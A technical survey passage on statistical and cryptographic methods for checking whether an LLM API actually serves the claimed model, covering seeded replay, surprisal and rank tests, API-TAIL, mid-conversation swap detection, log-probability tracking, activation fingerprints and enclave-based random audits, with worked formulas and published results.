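Some faults leave most of the output unchanged. To simulate one, Karvonen and colleagues changed the sampler so that, 1% of the time, it picked uniformly at random from the k highest-ranked tokens. They tried k = 2 and k = 32.

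For Llama, the average margin detected both versions of the fault with fairly small batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with the pooled baseline, the average margin detected the fault with k = 32 less well than the average surprisal did, and it did not detect the fault with k = 2.

With k = 2, the faulty sampler picks the correct token about half the time by chance, so around one token in 200 is wrong. The faulty run matched 99% of the verifier's tokens, and the honest run on a single A100 matched 97%. An average over all tokens can therefore give the faulty provider a better score than an honest one with an older GPU.

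A tail-focused statistic avoids this by zeroing out ordinary mismatches. The researchers kept the same replay and token scores, set every score below the 99.99th percentile of the honest scores to zero, and then averaged the batch as before. Tokens that the filters excluded still counted at the cap. With 10,000 tokens, this statistic separated the k = 2 fault from honest runs perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 at false-alarm rates below 1%.

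Excluded tokens probably account for most of the improvement. The filters excluded 0.31% of tokens in the faulty run and at most 0.12% in the honest vLLM runs. In 10,000 tokens, that is about 31 exclusions compared with at most 12, and these counts typically vary by chance by about 6 and 3. In 300 tokens, the expected counts are about 0.9 and at most 0.4, which are too close to tell the runs apart. A rare fault therefore still takes thousands of tokens to detect, even with a suitable statistic.

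The tail-focused statistic is less suitable for detecting quantization because it discards the many small mismatches that quantization causes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend computing several statistics in parallel, which takes little extra computation once the replay is done. But each additional test adds another chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider. Five tests with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could flag up to 5% of honest batches, so a verifier who uses all five should set a stricter threshold for each.

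### Whether the results apply to a different model

These experiments varied the precision, the sampler and the seed, but never replaced the claimed model with another one, so they do not directly show how many tokens it takes to detect a substitution.

A much smaller model should be easier to detect than a quantized copy, because its logits differ more. Guo and colleagues measured this difference using the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability has moved to other tokens. They compared each run with a full-precision copy of the claimed model and counted the positions with large distances:

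| Claimed model | What actually ran | Distance above 0.1 | Distance above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The same model, 16-bit | 0.017% | 0.0002% |
| Llama 3 70B | The same model, 8-bit | 1.7% | 0.054% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same model, 16-bit | 0.17% | 0.006% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same model, 8-bit | 4.8% | 0.42% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 15% |

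The smaller models exceeded a distance of 0.1 about six times as often as the 8-bit copies. They exceeded 0.3 about 35 times as often for Qwen and 115 times as often for Llama, so large distances separate a smaller model from a quantized one especially well.

This is evidence that a seeded replay would detect such substitutes quickly. It does not show how many tokens the replay would need, because the comparison used the provider's logits, which contain much more information than the tokens alone. Both substitutes were also less than half the size of the claimed model.

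A substitute that closely resembles the claimed model could be much harder to detect. *API-TAIL*, which tests text without a shared seed, had the most difficulty detecting the previous release of the claimed model. A lightly fine-tuned copy might also match the reference model's tokens more often than a 4-bit copy does. The 300-token figure therefore applies only to substitutes that differ from the reference model in their tokens at least as much as a 4-bit copy does.

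For the requests the verifier checked, a good score still rules out many substitute models. If 99% of several thousand sampled tokens match under a shared seed, the model that produced them must have had almost the same probabilities as the reference. An unrelated or much smaller model would be very unlikely to match that often.

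## Replay when the API returns only sampled text

Without the provider's seed and sampling code, a verifier can still replay sampled replies through the reference model, but can't work out which token the provider should have returned at each position. The replay shows only how typical the replies are of the claimed model. This test needs more text than comparing seeded margins does, and its result can depend on sampling settings that honest providers never disclosed.

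### Average surprisal

The simplest score is the average surprisal of the returned tokens, also called the cross-entropy:

average surprisal = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(returned token)

Suppose the reference model gives the candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. Their surprisals are about 0.5, 0.9 and 3.5. Over many such choices, an honest provider's surprisal will average about 0.79, the entropy of the three probabilities. A quantized copy that returned C more than 3% of the time, at the expense of A and B, would have a higher average.

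Karvonen and colleagues recommend average surprisal as a fallback for providers that don't expose their seeds. They estimate that it needs 5 to 10 times as many samples as seeded margins to detect faults such as quantization. This is probably because a verifier without the seed can't tell mistakes from unlikely draws such as C, which an honest provider returns about 3 times in 100. With the seed, almost all honest margins are zero, so there is much less random variation to average out.

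Surprisal does better than the average margin on a few faults. With the pooled honest baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B, average surprisal detected both a temperature of 1.1 and the sampler that sometimes chose at random between the top two tokens, while the average margin missed them. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the text, which surprisal measures directly.

Average surprisal also depends on the content of the text. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model has a much lower average when it writes consecutive numbers than when it writes random ones, even if it samples correctly both times. A verifier who uses this score therefore needs an honest baseline from the same prompts, or at least the same kind of prompts.

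### When a wrong model has the right average

A wrong model can have the same average surprisal as the right one. Karvonen and colleagues ran two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one with 4-bit weights and one with an 8-bit cache, and adjusted each copy's sampling temperature until its average surprisal matched that of the reference setup. Detectors based on surprisal then did little better than guessing, but seeded margins still detected both copies.

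The same thing could happen without any intent to deceive. A provider might serve a quantized model at a default temperature slightly below the one the verifier assumes. Quantization raises the average and the lower temperature reduces it, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

At temperature zero this problem mostly disappears, because there are no random draws to adjust. In the audit of five Llama providers, surprisal and margins gave similar results. A provider could still generate several candidate replies and return the least surprising one, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would take extra computation and time.

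### Ranking a reply among the reference model's own replies

A verifier can remove most of the topic's effect by comparing each reply with the reference model's replies to the same prompt. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues request one reply per prompt from the API and generate 100 with the reference model. They replay all 101 replies and score each one.

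The score is the average log-rank. At each position, the verifier sorts the vocabulary by the reference model's probabilities, finds the returned token's rank and takes the logarithm of that rank. A reply containing only the reference model's top choices scores 0. The reply "A, B, C" in the example would score (ln 1 + ln 2 + ln 3)/3, or about 0.60. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four others, including average log-probability, and found that it separated different models best.

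If s_i is the score of the API's reply to prompt i, and s_ij are the scores of the m reference replies, the API's reply has the rank

r_i = (1/m) · [ #{j : s_ij < s_i} + U_i · #{j : s_ij = s_i} ]

where U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 70 of the 100 reference replies score lower than the API's reply, 4 tie with it and U_i is 0.5, the rank is 0.72.

If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is just another draw from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This holds for predictable and unpredictable prompts alike. A different model tends to produce ranks that cluster, often near 1. The verifier measures the clustering with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and compares them with evenly spaced values:

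ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i) ]²

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. Four prompts are too few for a reliable decision, so Zhu and colleagues use 100 and flag the API if a statistic at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

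The customer makes only one API request per prompt and can use ordinary prompts, but the verifier must generate 10,000 replies locally to check 100 prompts. Checking the same 100 API replies with seeded margins would take 100 forward passes and no generation.

### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* avoids replay altogether. The verifier collects several replies to each prompt from the API and several from a trusted source, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. If the API runs the trusted model, a reply from the API should resemble a trusted reply as much as two trusted replies resemble each other. The test statistic is

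(average match within the API's set) + (average match within the trusted set) − 2 · (average match between the sets)

If these averages were 12, 10 and 8 characters, the statistic would be 6. For two sets from the same model, it would be close to zero. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy. It does not use logits, so a verifier with trusted replies doesn't need the weights. The verifier can also compare an API with the same API a month earlier.

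In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial Llama endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with a budget of 100 API requests each. They varied the share of replies from the wrong configuration between 0 and 100% and averaged the power over that range. A test that flagged 5% of all batches at random would score 0.05 on this measure.

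| What the API served instead | Rank test | Test from *Model Equality Testing* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models in 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test was usually better, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. When the same model ran on a different type of GPU, the rank test raised a false alarm 6% to 9% of the time and the other test 8% to 14%, both above the intended 5%.

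Small formatting differences can distort the results of a test that compares characters. One hosting service omitted the space at the start of each Mistral reply, which shifted every later character by one position. The character test flagged that service every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the character test flagged it 21% of the time.

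### Settings that honest providers do not disclose

The rank test assumes that the verifier knows the provider's decoding settings. If the provider uses a lower temperature than the verifier expects, its replies will contain fewer unlikely tokens, and the ranks of the sampled tokens will cluster near 0 even if it serves the right model. *Model Equality Testing* took a first step towards allowing for this kind of variation by accepting two versions of each Llama model, with 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and flagging an endpoint only if its replies differed from both.

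*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, takes many more undocumented settings into account. For example, the developer of Qwen applied a presence penalty on its own endpoint, subtracting about 1.5 from the logit of every token that had already appeared.

The method relies on a difference between changing these settings and partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. A changed setting makes all the replies in a batch somewhat more or less surprising, whereas partial substitution leaves most replies unchanged and replaces a few with ones that are very unusual for the claimed model.

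### How API-TAIL scores a reply

The verifier replays each reply and computes three quantities at every position t for a given temperature T: the surprisal s_t(T) of the returned token, the entropy H_t(T), which is the surprisal the reference model would produce on average, and the variance σ²_t(T) of that surprisal. The score of the whole reply is its standardized excess surprisal:

z(T) = Σ_t [ s_t(T) − H_t(T) ] / √( Σ_t σ²_t(T) )

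In the example with A, B and C, the entropy is 0.79 and the standard deviation of the surprisal is about 0.5. For a reply of 30 such choices, the denominator would be about 2.8. A reply with 17 As, 12 Bs and 1 C is close to what the reference model would write, and its z is about 0.1. A reply with 15 As, 10 Bs and 5 Cs has a z of about 4.

Subtracting the entropy removes much of average surprisal's dependence on topic. When a model counts upwards, both the surprisal and the entropy are close to zero, so a correct list of numbers does not look unusually good. For long enough replies from the reference model at temperature T, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

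### One temperature for the whole batch

The verifier does not know the provider's temperature, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the replies' z scores closest to zero. If an honest provider samples at 0.7, the scores are centered on zero at that temperature but would be mostly negative if the verifier assumed 1.0. The fitted temperature can also compensate for part of the effect of a penalty or a system prompt.

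A few substituted replies change the fitted temperature only slightly, so they can still stand out after the adjustment. In one test, replacing 10% of a batch of short Qwen replies raised the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57.

The verifier then counts the replies with a z above 3. If the scores were perfectly normally distributed, a batch of 200 would contain an average of 0.27 such replies. Honest batches can contain more, because penalties and system prompts do not act exactly like a change of temperature. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. They simulated 2,000 audits for each configuration and found the count that 95% of them did not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

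Suppose 20 of 200 replies have a z of 4 and the others average zero. The batch average is only 0.4, which a small change of temperature could explain. But about 20 replies are above 3, a count far over the threshold. Counting unusual replies therefore works better than averaging when a provider uses a different model for only some replies.

How the verifier fits the temperature also affects power. The usual statistical method, maximum likelihood, gives more weight to replies with more variable surprisal. With long Qwen replies, it would have raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and reduced power from 69% to 6%. With no adjustment, power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and request type.

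### Honest endpoints and constructed substitutions

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many companies sell through the OpenRouter gateway. Short requests used a temperature of 0.5 and limited replies to 30 tokens, while ordinary requests used the provider's default settings and allowed up to 400 tokens. An audit used 200 requests, cost less than 16 US cents and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

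Of the 26 endpoints counted as plainly honest, 23 had false-alarm rates below 1% with both types of request, and the highest rate among all 26 was 6.9%. These rates required including penalties in the list of legitimate configurations. Without them, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-request audits.

To measure power, the researchers mixed replies from the claimed model with real API replies from other models. This table shows the power when 10% of the 200 replies came from the substitute:

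| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
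| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. Longer replies usually made detection easier, probably because each one contains more tokens that can reveal the substitute. Doubling the number of requests also helped, raising power from 33% to 62% for short replies from the third-party copy of Qwen3.6-27B.

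These mixtures are somewhat easier to analyze than a real provider's traffic. The researchers generated the honest part of each batch locally with default settings, so they did not measure the test's power against a provider that also applies penalties. They also never replaced more than a quarter of the replies. If a provider replaced all of them, the test would fit the temperature to the substitute instead of the claimed model, and might work less well than these figures suggest.

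### Where API-TAIL fails

Qwen3.6-27B is the release before Qwen3.8-27B. When replies were long, the test rarely detected the copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the developer's own platform, with power of at most 7% even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted. When another company served the same model, power was 69% with 200 requests and a tenth of the replies substituted, so the similarity of the two releases can't be the only reason for the failure. Different serving settings are a plausible cause, but the paper does not identify one.

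The test is also a poor way to detect quantization. Eight endpoints served 4-bit weights, and with short replies the test flagged them in at most 1.3% of audits. With long replies, it never flagged the three Qwen endpoints, and it flagged the five Gemma endpoints between 2% and 53% of the time. Most of those five also ignored the temperature setting, and one added its own system prompt, so the weights may have contributed little to these flags. The list of legitimate configurations includes 4-bit copies, so a customer who objects to them would need a different list and probably a different test.

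An endpoint publicly documented as adding its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A different system prompt can change the replies in ways that neither the one default prompt on the list nor a fitted temperature covers. If the provider publishes the prompt, the verifier can put it into the replay. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a hidden instruction from a different model.

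The false-alarm figures exclude endpoints that used 4-bit weights, documented their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Ten of the 37 endpoints the researchers examined did at least one of these, and another lacked the data needed to classify it. An auditor who picks a provider at random therefore can't assume that the false-alarm rate of 6.9% applies.

The verifier also needs the reference model's logits for the whole vocabulary, but many hosted models return log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Limiting the calculation to 20 tokens reduced power for long Qwen replies from 69% to 8%, because the substitute's most revealing tokens were often outside the top 20.

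### The comparison with rival tests

*API-TAIL* reports that the rank test and *Model Equality Testing* had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 short requests. TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that made the comparison, developed one of the three methods and adapted the other two, but it fixed the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any API replies.

The adaptations to these tests affect how their results should be interpreted. The character-matching test normally uses about ten replies per prompt from each side, but here it had two. In a separate check with ten, it still had no power, even when a quarter of the replies were substitutes. The rank test kept its 100 local replies per prompt, but TokenRhythm Technologies changed the formula slightly and calibrated the test on the whole list of configurations.

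That calibration is probably the main reason for the zeros. Both rival tests are highly sensitive to temperature, so a threshold high enough to accept every temperature on the list is too high to detect a small share of substituted replies. The result is good evidence against using them when the provider's settings are unknown, but it is little evidence about how they perform when the provider states its settings and follows them, which is the case Zhu and colleagues designed their test for.

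### Estimating the share of substituted replies

A customer may also want to know what share of requests went to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates this share without replay. Its method repeatedly prompts the API for random digits or strings, because different models produce different distributions of answers. A classifier trained on known models then marks the answers that are unusual for the claimed model.

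Suppose that α is the share of unusual answers from the claimed model, q the share from the substitute and f the share from the API. The estimate of the substituted fraction is

ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

If the claimed model gives unusual answers 2% of the time, the substitute 50% and the API 14%, then ε is 0.12/0.48, or 25%. The verifier must have tested the substitute in advance to know q, its rate of unusual answers. If the substitute is unknown, setting q to 1 gives a lower limit on ε, which here is about 12%.

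When 30% of requests went to a substitute, the method had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Its estimates were within 4 percentage points for known substitutes. These figures cover only pairs of models whose random answers differ enough. In another experiment, the method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that sold the same model, which the researchers attributed to quantization and different kernels. The test would be too sensitive for a verifier who considers those differences legitimate.

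### A swap in the middle of a conversation

A reseller can also serve the first few replies in a conversation with the claimed model and the rest with a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) calculates that switching after the fourth of eight turns would cut a reseller's bill by 52% to 61%.

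Tian found that a model that takes over a conversation from another partly imitates the earlier model's style, which makes it harder to recognize. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a text classifier detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 97% of its own conversations, but in only 72% of those it took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Detection of Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, fell from 87% to 54%. When the conversation had begun with GPT-6.1 Sol, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

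To find out what the second model was imitating, Tian rewrote the earlier replies in a third model's style without changing their content. The next reply then resembled the third model instead. This suggests that the style of the conversation matters more than its subject.

A model's replies also change over a long conversation. When asked for a random digit in a fresh conversation, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 94% of the time, but late in a long conversation it answered 7 77% of the time. Tests that compared late replies with references from fresh conversations therefore reported a different model even when the API served the correct one. The character-matching test from *Model Equality Testing* made this error in 55% to 100% of trials for each of nine models.

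Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the claimed model the same conversation and asks it for four replies of its own. It then ranks the audited reply among them by how much each resembles the claimed model. This is similar to the rank test by Zhu and colleagues, but the reference replies can come from the developer's API, so it also works for closed models. A single turn proves little, because even an honest reply will come last of the five a fifth of the time. The verifier combines the ranks u_t of several turns in Fisher's statistic:

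−2 · Σ_t ln u_t

Over four turns, an honest provider scores 8 on average, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 15.5. A provider whose reply comes last every time would score about 21 on average. In tests with Sonnet and Sol as the claimed models, LINEUP detected 81% of the swapped conversations after four turns, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The 16 reference replies cost about 45 US cents for Sonnet. The verifier has to request them at about the same time as the audited replies. In an earlier run with a delay of two to four days, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations.

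A replay partly accounts for earlier turns automatically, since the reference model processes the actual conversation before it scores each new token. In Tian's experiments with open-weight models, ranking replies by their average log-probability detected about as many model swaps as ranking them with a neural classifier. But an alarm threshold set on single questions may still be wrong for long conversations, so the baseline of replies known to come from the claimed model should include conversations of similar length.

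Log-probability flagged every conversation in which the right model had used a different temperature, while the neural classifier flagged at most 14% of the conversations with harmless changes, such as a new temperature or an added system prompt. Fitting the temperature, as *API-TAIL* does, might reduce log-probability's false alarms here too, but *API-TAIL* did not test swaps in mid-conversation.

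## Comparing log-probabilities and activations supplied by the provider

A verifier who replays text learns little from most tokens, because a wrong configuration usually produces the same token as the right one. If the provider also returns log-probabilities or activations from its own computation, the verifier can compare them with the reference model's values at every position, even where the tokens agree.

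Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.58, which is a log-probability of −0.545. The provider returns A with a probability of 0.61, which is a log-probability of −0.494. The verifier expected A, so the margin is zero, and a verifier with only the text would see nothing wrong. But the log-probabilities differ by 0.05, and in the engines that Pape and colleagues measured, differences for the top token under honest serving were mostly below 0.01. A few positions like this would therefore be suspicious.

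The provider can supply log-probabilities, which some APIs already return, or activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network. It would have to modify its software to record activations.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter gateway returned log-probabilities on request, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. These included endpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, all the available xAI models and many open-weight models.

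If an API reports these values at a temperature of 1, as Chauvin and colleagues assume, the values do not depend on the provider's sampling settings. The verifier then doesn't have to guess the temperature, but also can't use the values to detect a faulty sampler. The values still contain the usual noise. For example, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated around stable averages over two weeks.

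Few closed APIs return log-probabilities for text that the customer supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed these values, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned them only for tokens they had generated. The other closed endpoints tested rejected the request or returned no usable values. Replay is unaffected by this limit because the reference model computes the log-probabilities.

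### Comparing the leading candidates

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a test that Inference.net developed for its network of up to 10,000 GPUs. Anyone with a GPU can join the network and answer customers' requests, so the company has to check that each owner runs the promised model.

The owner returns the log-probabilities of the 20 leading tokens at each position, rounded to 0.001 and compressed to 25–31 bytes per token. The verifier chooses ten random positions in the reply and computes the reference model's 20 leading tokens there. It keeps the tokens that appear in both lists and pools their log-probabilities into two sets of up to 200 values, one from each side. It then compares the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

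D = max over x of | F(x) − G(x) |

F(x) is the share of the provider's values that are at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the verifier's values. If 40% of the provider's values and 46% of the verifier's are at or below −5, D is at least 0.06.

A standard formula converts D into a p-value, and the test accepts the provider if the p-value is at least 0.95. This is an unusual use of a p-value, because two independent samples from the same distribution would reach 0.95 only about 5% of the time. The two sets in LOGIC are not independent, because they contain the same tokens at the same positions. When the provider is honest, the sets are almost identical and the p-value is close to 1. Treating the p-value as a similarity score and setting the threshold from honest runs is safer.

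Singh tested the method with 10,000 prompts and Llama 3.2 3B as the claimed model:

| What the GPU owner ran | Typical p-value |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, on either of two GPU types | Above 0.999 |
| An 8-bit copy | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.006 |

The test separated honest and dishonest owners perfectly. With the conventional threshold of 0.05, it would have passed the 8-bit copy.

Pooling the values loses track of which provider value matches which reference value. If the provider gave A −0.5 and B −0.9 while the reference gave A −0.9 and B −0.5, the two sets would be identical and D would be zero. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching values, which would reveal the swap. Checking only ten positions saves little computation, because the reference model still has to process all the text before each of them.

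### One log-probability per token

A provider could return far fewer than 20 values per position. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee studied whether an auditor can tell if an API serves a descendant of a known model, such as a fine-tuned copy. Their auditor cannot choose the prompts and sees only one log-probability per returned token.

One score measures a gap in the likelihood of whole sequences and needs no trained classifier. Across 182 model variants in six families, it separated descendants from similar models in the same family with an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00. An AUC of 0.85 means that a descendant outscored a non-descendant 85% of the time, which is too unreliable for an accusation. The signal disappeared without the log-probabilities.

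The score could not identify which descendant the API was serving, so a customer who paid for the original model could receive a fine-tuned copy that counts as a match. Adversarial system prompts also defeated the score. Kim and Lee recommend using the method to decide which APIs to investigate further, and they argue that requiring one log-probability per token is modest enough to become a transparency standard.

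*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the harder problem of working out which models descend from which. It assumes more access, since the verifier must be able to submit any prompt and reply and get the log-probability of each token in the reply. The GPT-4o endpoints would not have allowed this.

### Comparing one API with another

A verifier without the weights can compare an endpoint's probabilities with those from the model developer's own API. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, do this for 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature zero and calculate a fidelity score:

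F = 100 · (1 − KL_sym / Z)

KL_sym is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Z is a constant that sets the scale. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, a score from 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified.

The main example was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model sold at 19 endpoints:

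| Type of endpoint | Number | Mean fidelity | Change in score on a hard mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 13 | 99.7 | None |
| 8-bit or "Turbo" | 6 | 92.1 | −9.0 points |

For this model, Gao and colleagues used a 16-bit endpoint run by Cerebras as the reference instead of a developer's API, which they acknowledge is a weaker comparison. The providers had labelled the six endpoints as 8-bit, "Turbo" or "Fast", so the result shows that the score separates known groups, although Gao and colleagues present it as detection of undisclosed quantization. In a real audit, the auditor would have to find an 8-bit copy among endpoints that are all labelled 16-bit.

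Chauvin and colleagues compare an API's log-probabilities at two different times. They send the prompt "x" ten times, request one output token and average the log-probability of each of the most likely tokens. They repeat this later and compute the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

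They tested this on 290 altered copies of five open models, some changed by as little as one step of fine-tuning. The AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the character-matching test from *Model Equality Testing*. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the character-matching test. They also monitored 189 real endpoints for over four months and found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks.

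This test also treats a change of GPU or serving software as a change to the API. A customer can use it to detect when an API has changed, then run a replay to check whether the new version still matches the claimed weights.

### Fingerprints of activations

At every position, each layer of a model produces a list of activations, typically at least 4,096 numbers. The last layer's list determines the logits. Sending that list in full would take thousands of bytes per token, so the provider sends a short summary, called a fingerprint, and the verifier computes its own fingerprint the same way during the replay.

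TOPLOC, a method from early 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put the size of this fingerprint at 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. TOPLOC uses one alarm threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues say this threshold misses small deviations such as quantization. When they calibrated a threshold for each model, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

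Their own method, Activation-DiFR, uses a random projection. The provider and the verifier generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed, which has nothing to do with the sampling seed. P has k rows and as many columns as there are activations, and its rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. If the provider's activations are a and the verifier's are â, the fingerprints and the distance between them are

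f = P · a,  f̂ = P · â

d = √( Σ_i (f_i − f̂_i)² )

Suppose there are four activations and two rows, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The provider's activations (2, 0, 1, −1) give the fingerprint (1, 2). If the verifier computes (2.2, 0, 1, −1), its fingerprint is (1.1, 2.1), and the distance between the fingerprints is 0.14. The distance between the full lists is 0.2, so the fingerprints keep most of the difference, and the provider sends half as many numbers.

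Two differences between activations can also cancel. If the verifier's activations were (2.1, 0, 0.9, −1), its fingerprint would again be (1, 2), and the distance would be zero. Such cancellation is unlikely with thousands of activations and a random matrix. Random projections approximately preserve relative distances if k is large enough, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

The fingerprint needs far fewer tokens than the comparison of seeded margins, where Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 300 tokens to reach 95% power against 4-bit weights. This table shows the average power for the same model at false-alarm rates below 1%, converted from the stricter AUC as before:

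| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 15% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% |
| 16 | 100% | Over 99% |

The ordinary AUC for 4-bit weights was already 0.9997 with two tokens, so a verifier can judge each reply separately instead of a whole batch.

The fingerprint cannot detect a wrong seed or temperature, because neither changes the activations for a given text. The ordinary AUC for these two faults was still about 0.85, probably because the classifier picked up differences between GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this can happen with a pooled baseline. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the power was only about 2%.

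They also measured how many bytes the provider has to send to reveal an 8-bit cache in 32 tokens, with an AUC of 0.999 at false-alarm rates below 1%:

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200s | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on an A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

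A fingerprint can average less than one byte per token because the provider does not have to record every token. For example, ten one-byte numbers for 32 tokens come to 0.31 bytes per token. With different GPUs, it takes more than twenty times as much data for Qwen3-30B-A3B to distinguish the effect of the cache from the noise an honest provider would produce.

### Random audits of a model with secret weights

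IMMACULATE, a framework by Guo and colleagues, lets an auditor check a closed model without seeing its weights. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model so that it can't switch to a different reference later. For each reply, the provider records the logits behind every token and every choice of experts, and sends a hash of this record with the reply.

The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving a reply, it identifies itself and demands an audit. The provider must then run the full-precision model on the same text inside a TDX enclave, a protected area of a processor. The program in the enclave checks the record against the hash, forces the model to make the recorded choices, and reports only how far the recorded logits are from the full-precision ones.

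At each position, the distance can be the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, p and q:

TV = ½ · Σ_i | p_i − q_i |

If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03 in one run and 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04 in the other, the distance is 0.03. The auditor counts the share of positions where the distance exceeds a first threshold and flags the reply if that share exceeds a second threshold. To choose the thresholds, the provider must run both its real model and the quantized copy that the audit should catch.

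This rule detected the following shares of individual replies:

| Claimed model | What actually ran | School mathematics | Two sets of factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% and 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 96% | 96% and 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | The same model, 8-bit | 9.0% | 9.7% and 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same model, 8-bit | 1.3% | 3.6% and 2.0% |

If a provider uses the smaller Llama for a tenth of its requests, about 70 random audits reduce its chance of going undetected to 5%, even at the 42% detection rate. If it uses the 8-bit Qwen copy instead, which is detected at a 1.3% rate, the same reduction takes about 2,300 audits.

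Guo and colleagues estimate a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 replies. They tested only thousands of replies, saw no false alarms, and calculated the rate with a statistical model of extreme values. An auditor who plans to act on a few flags relies heavily on that estimate.

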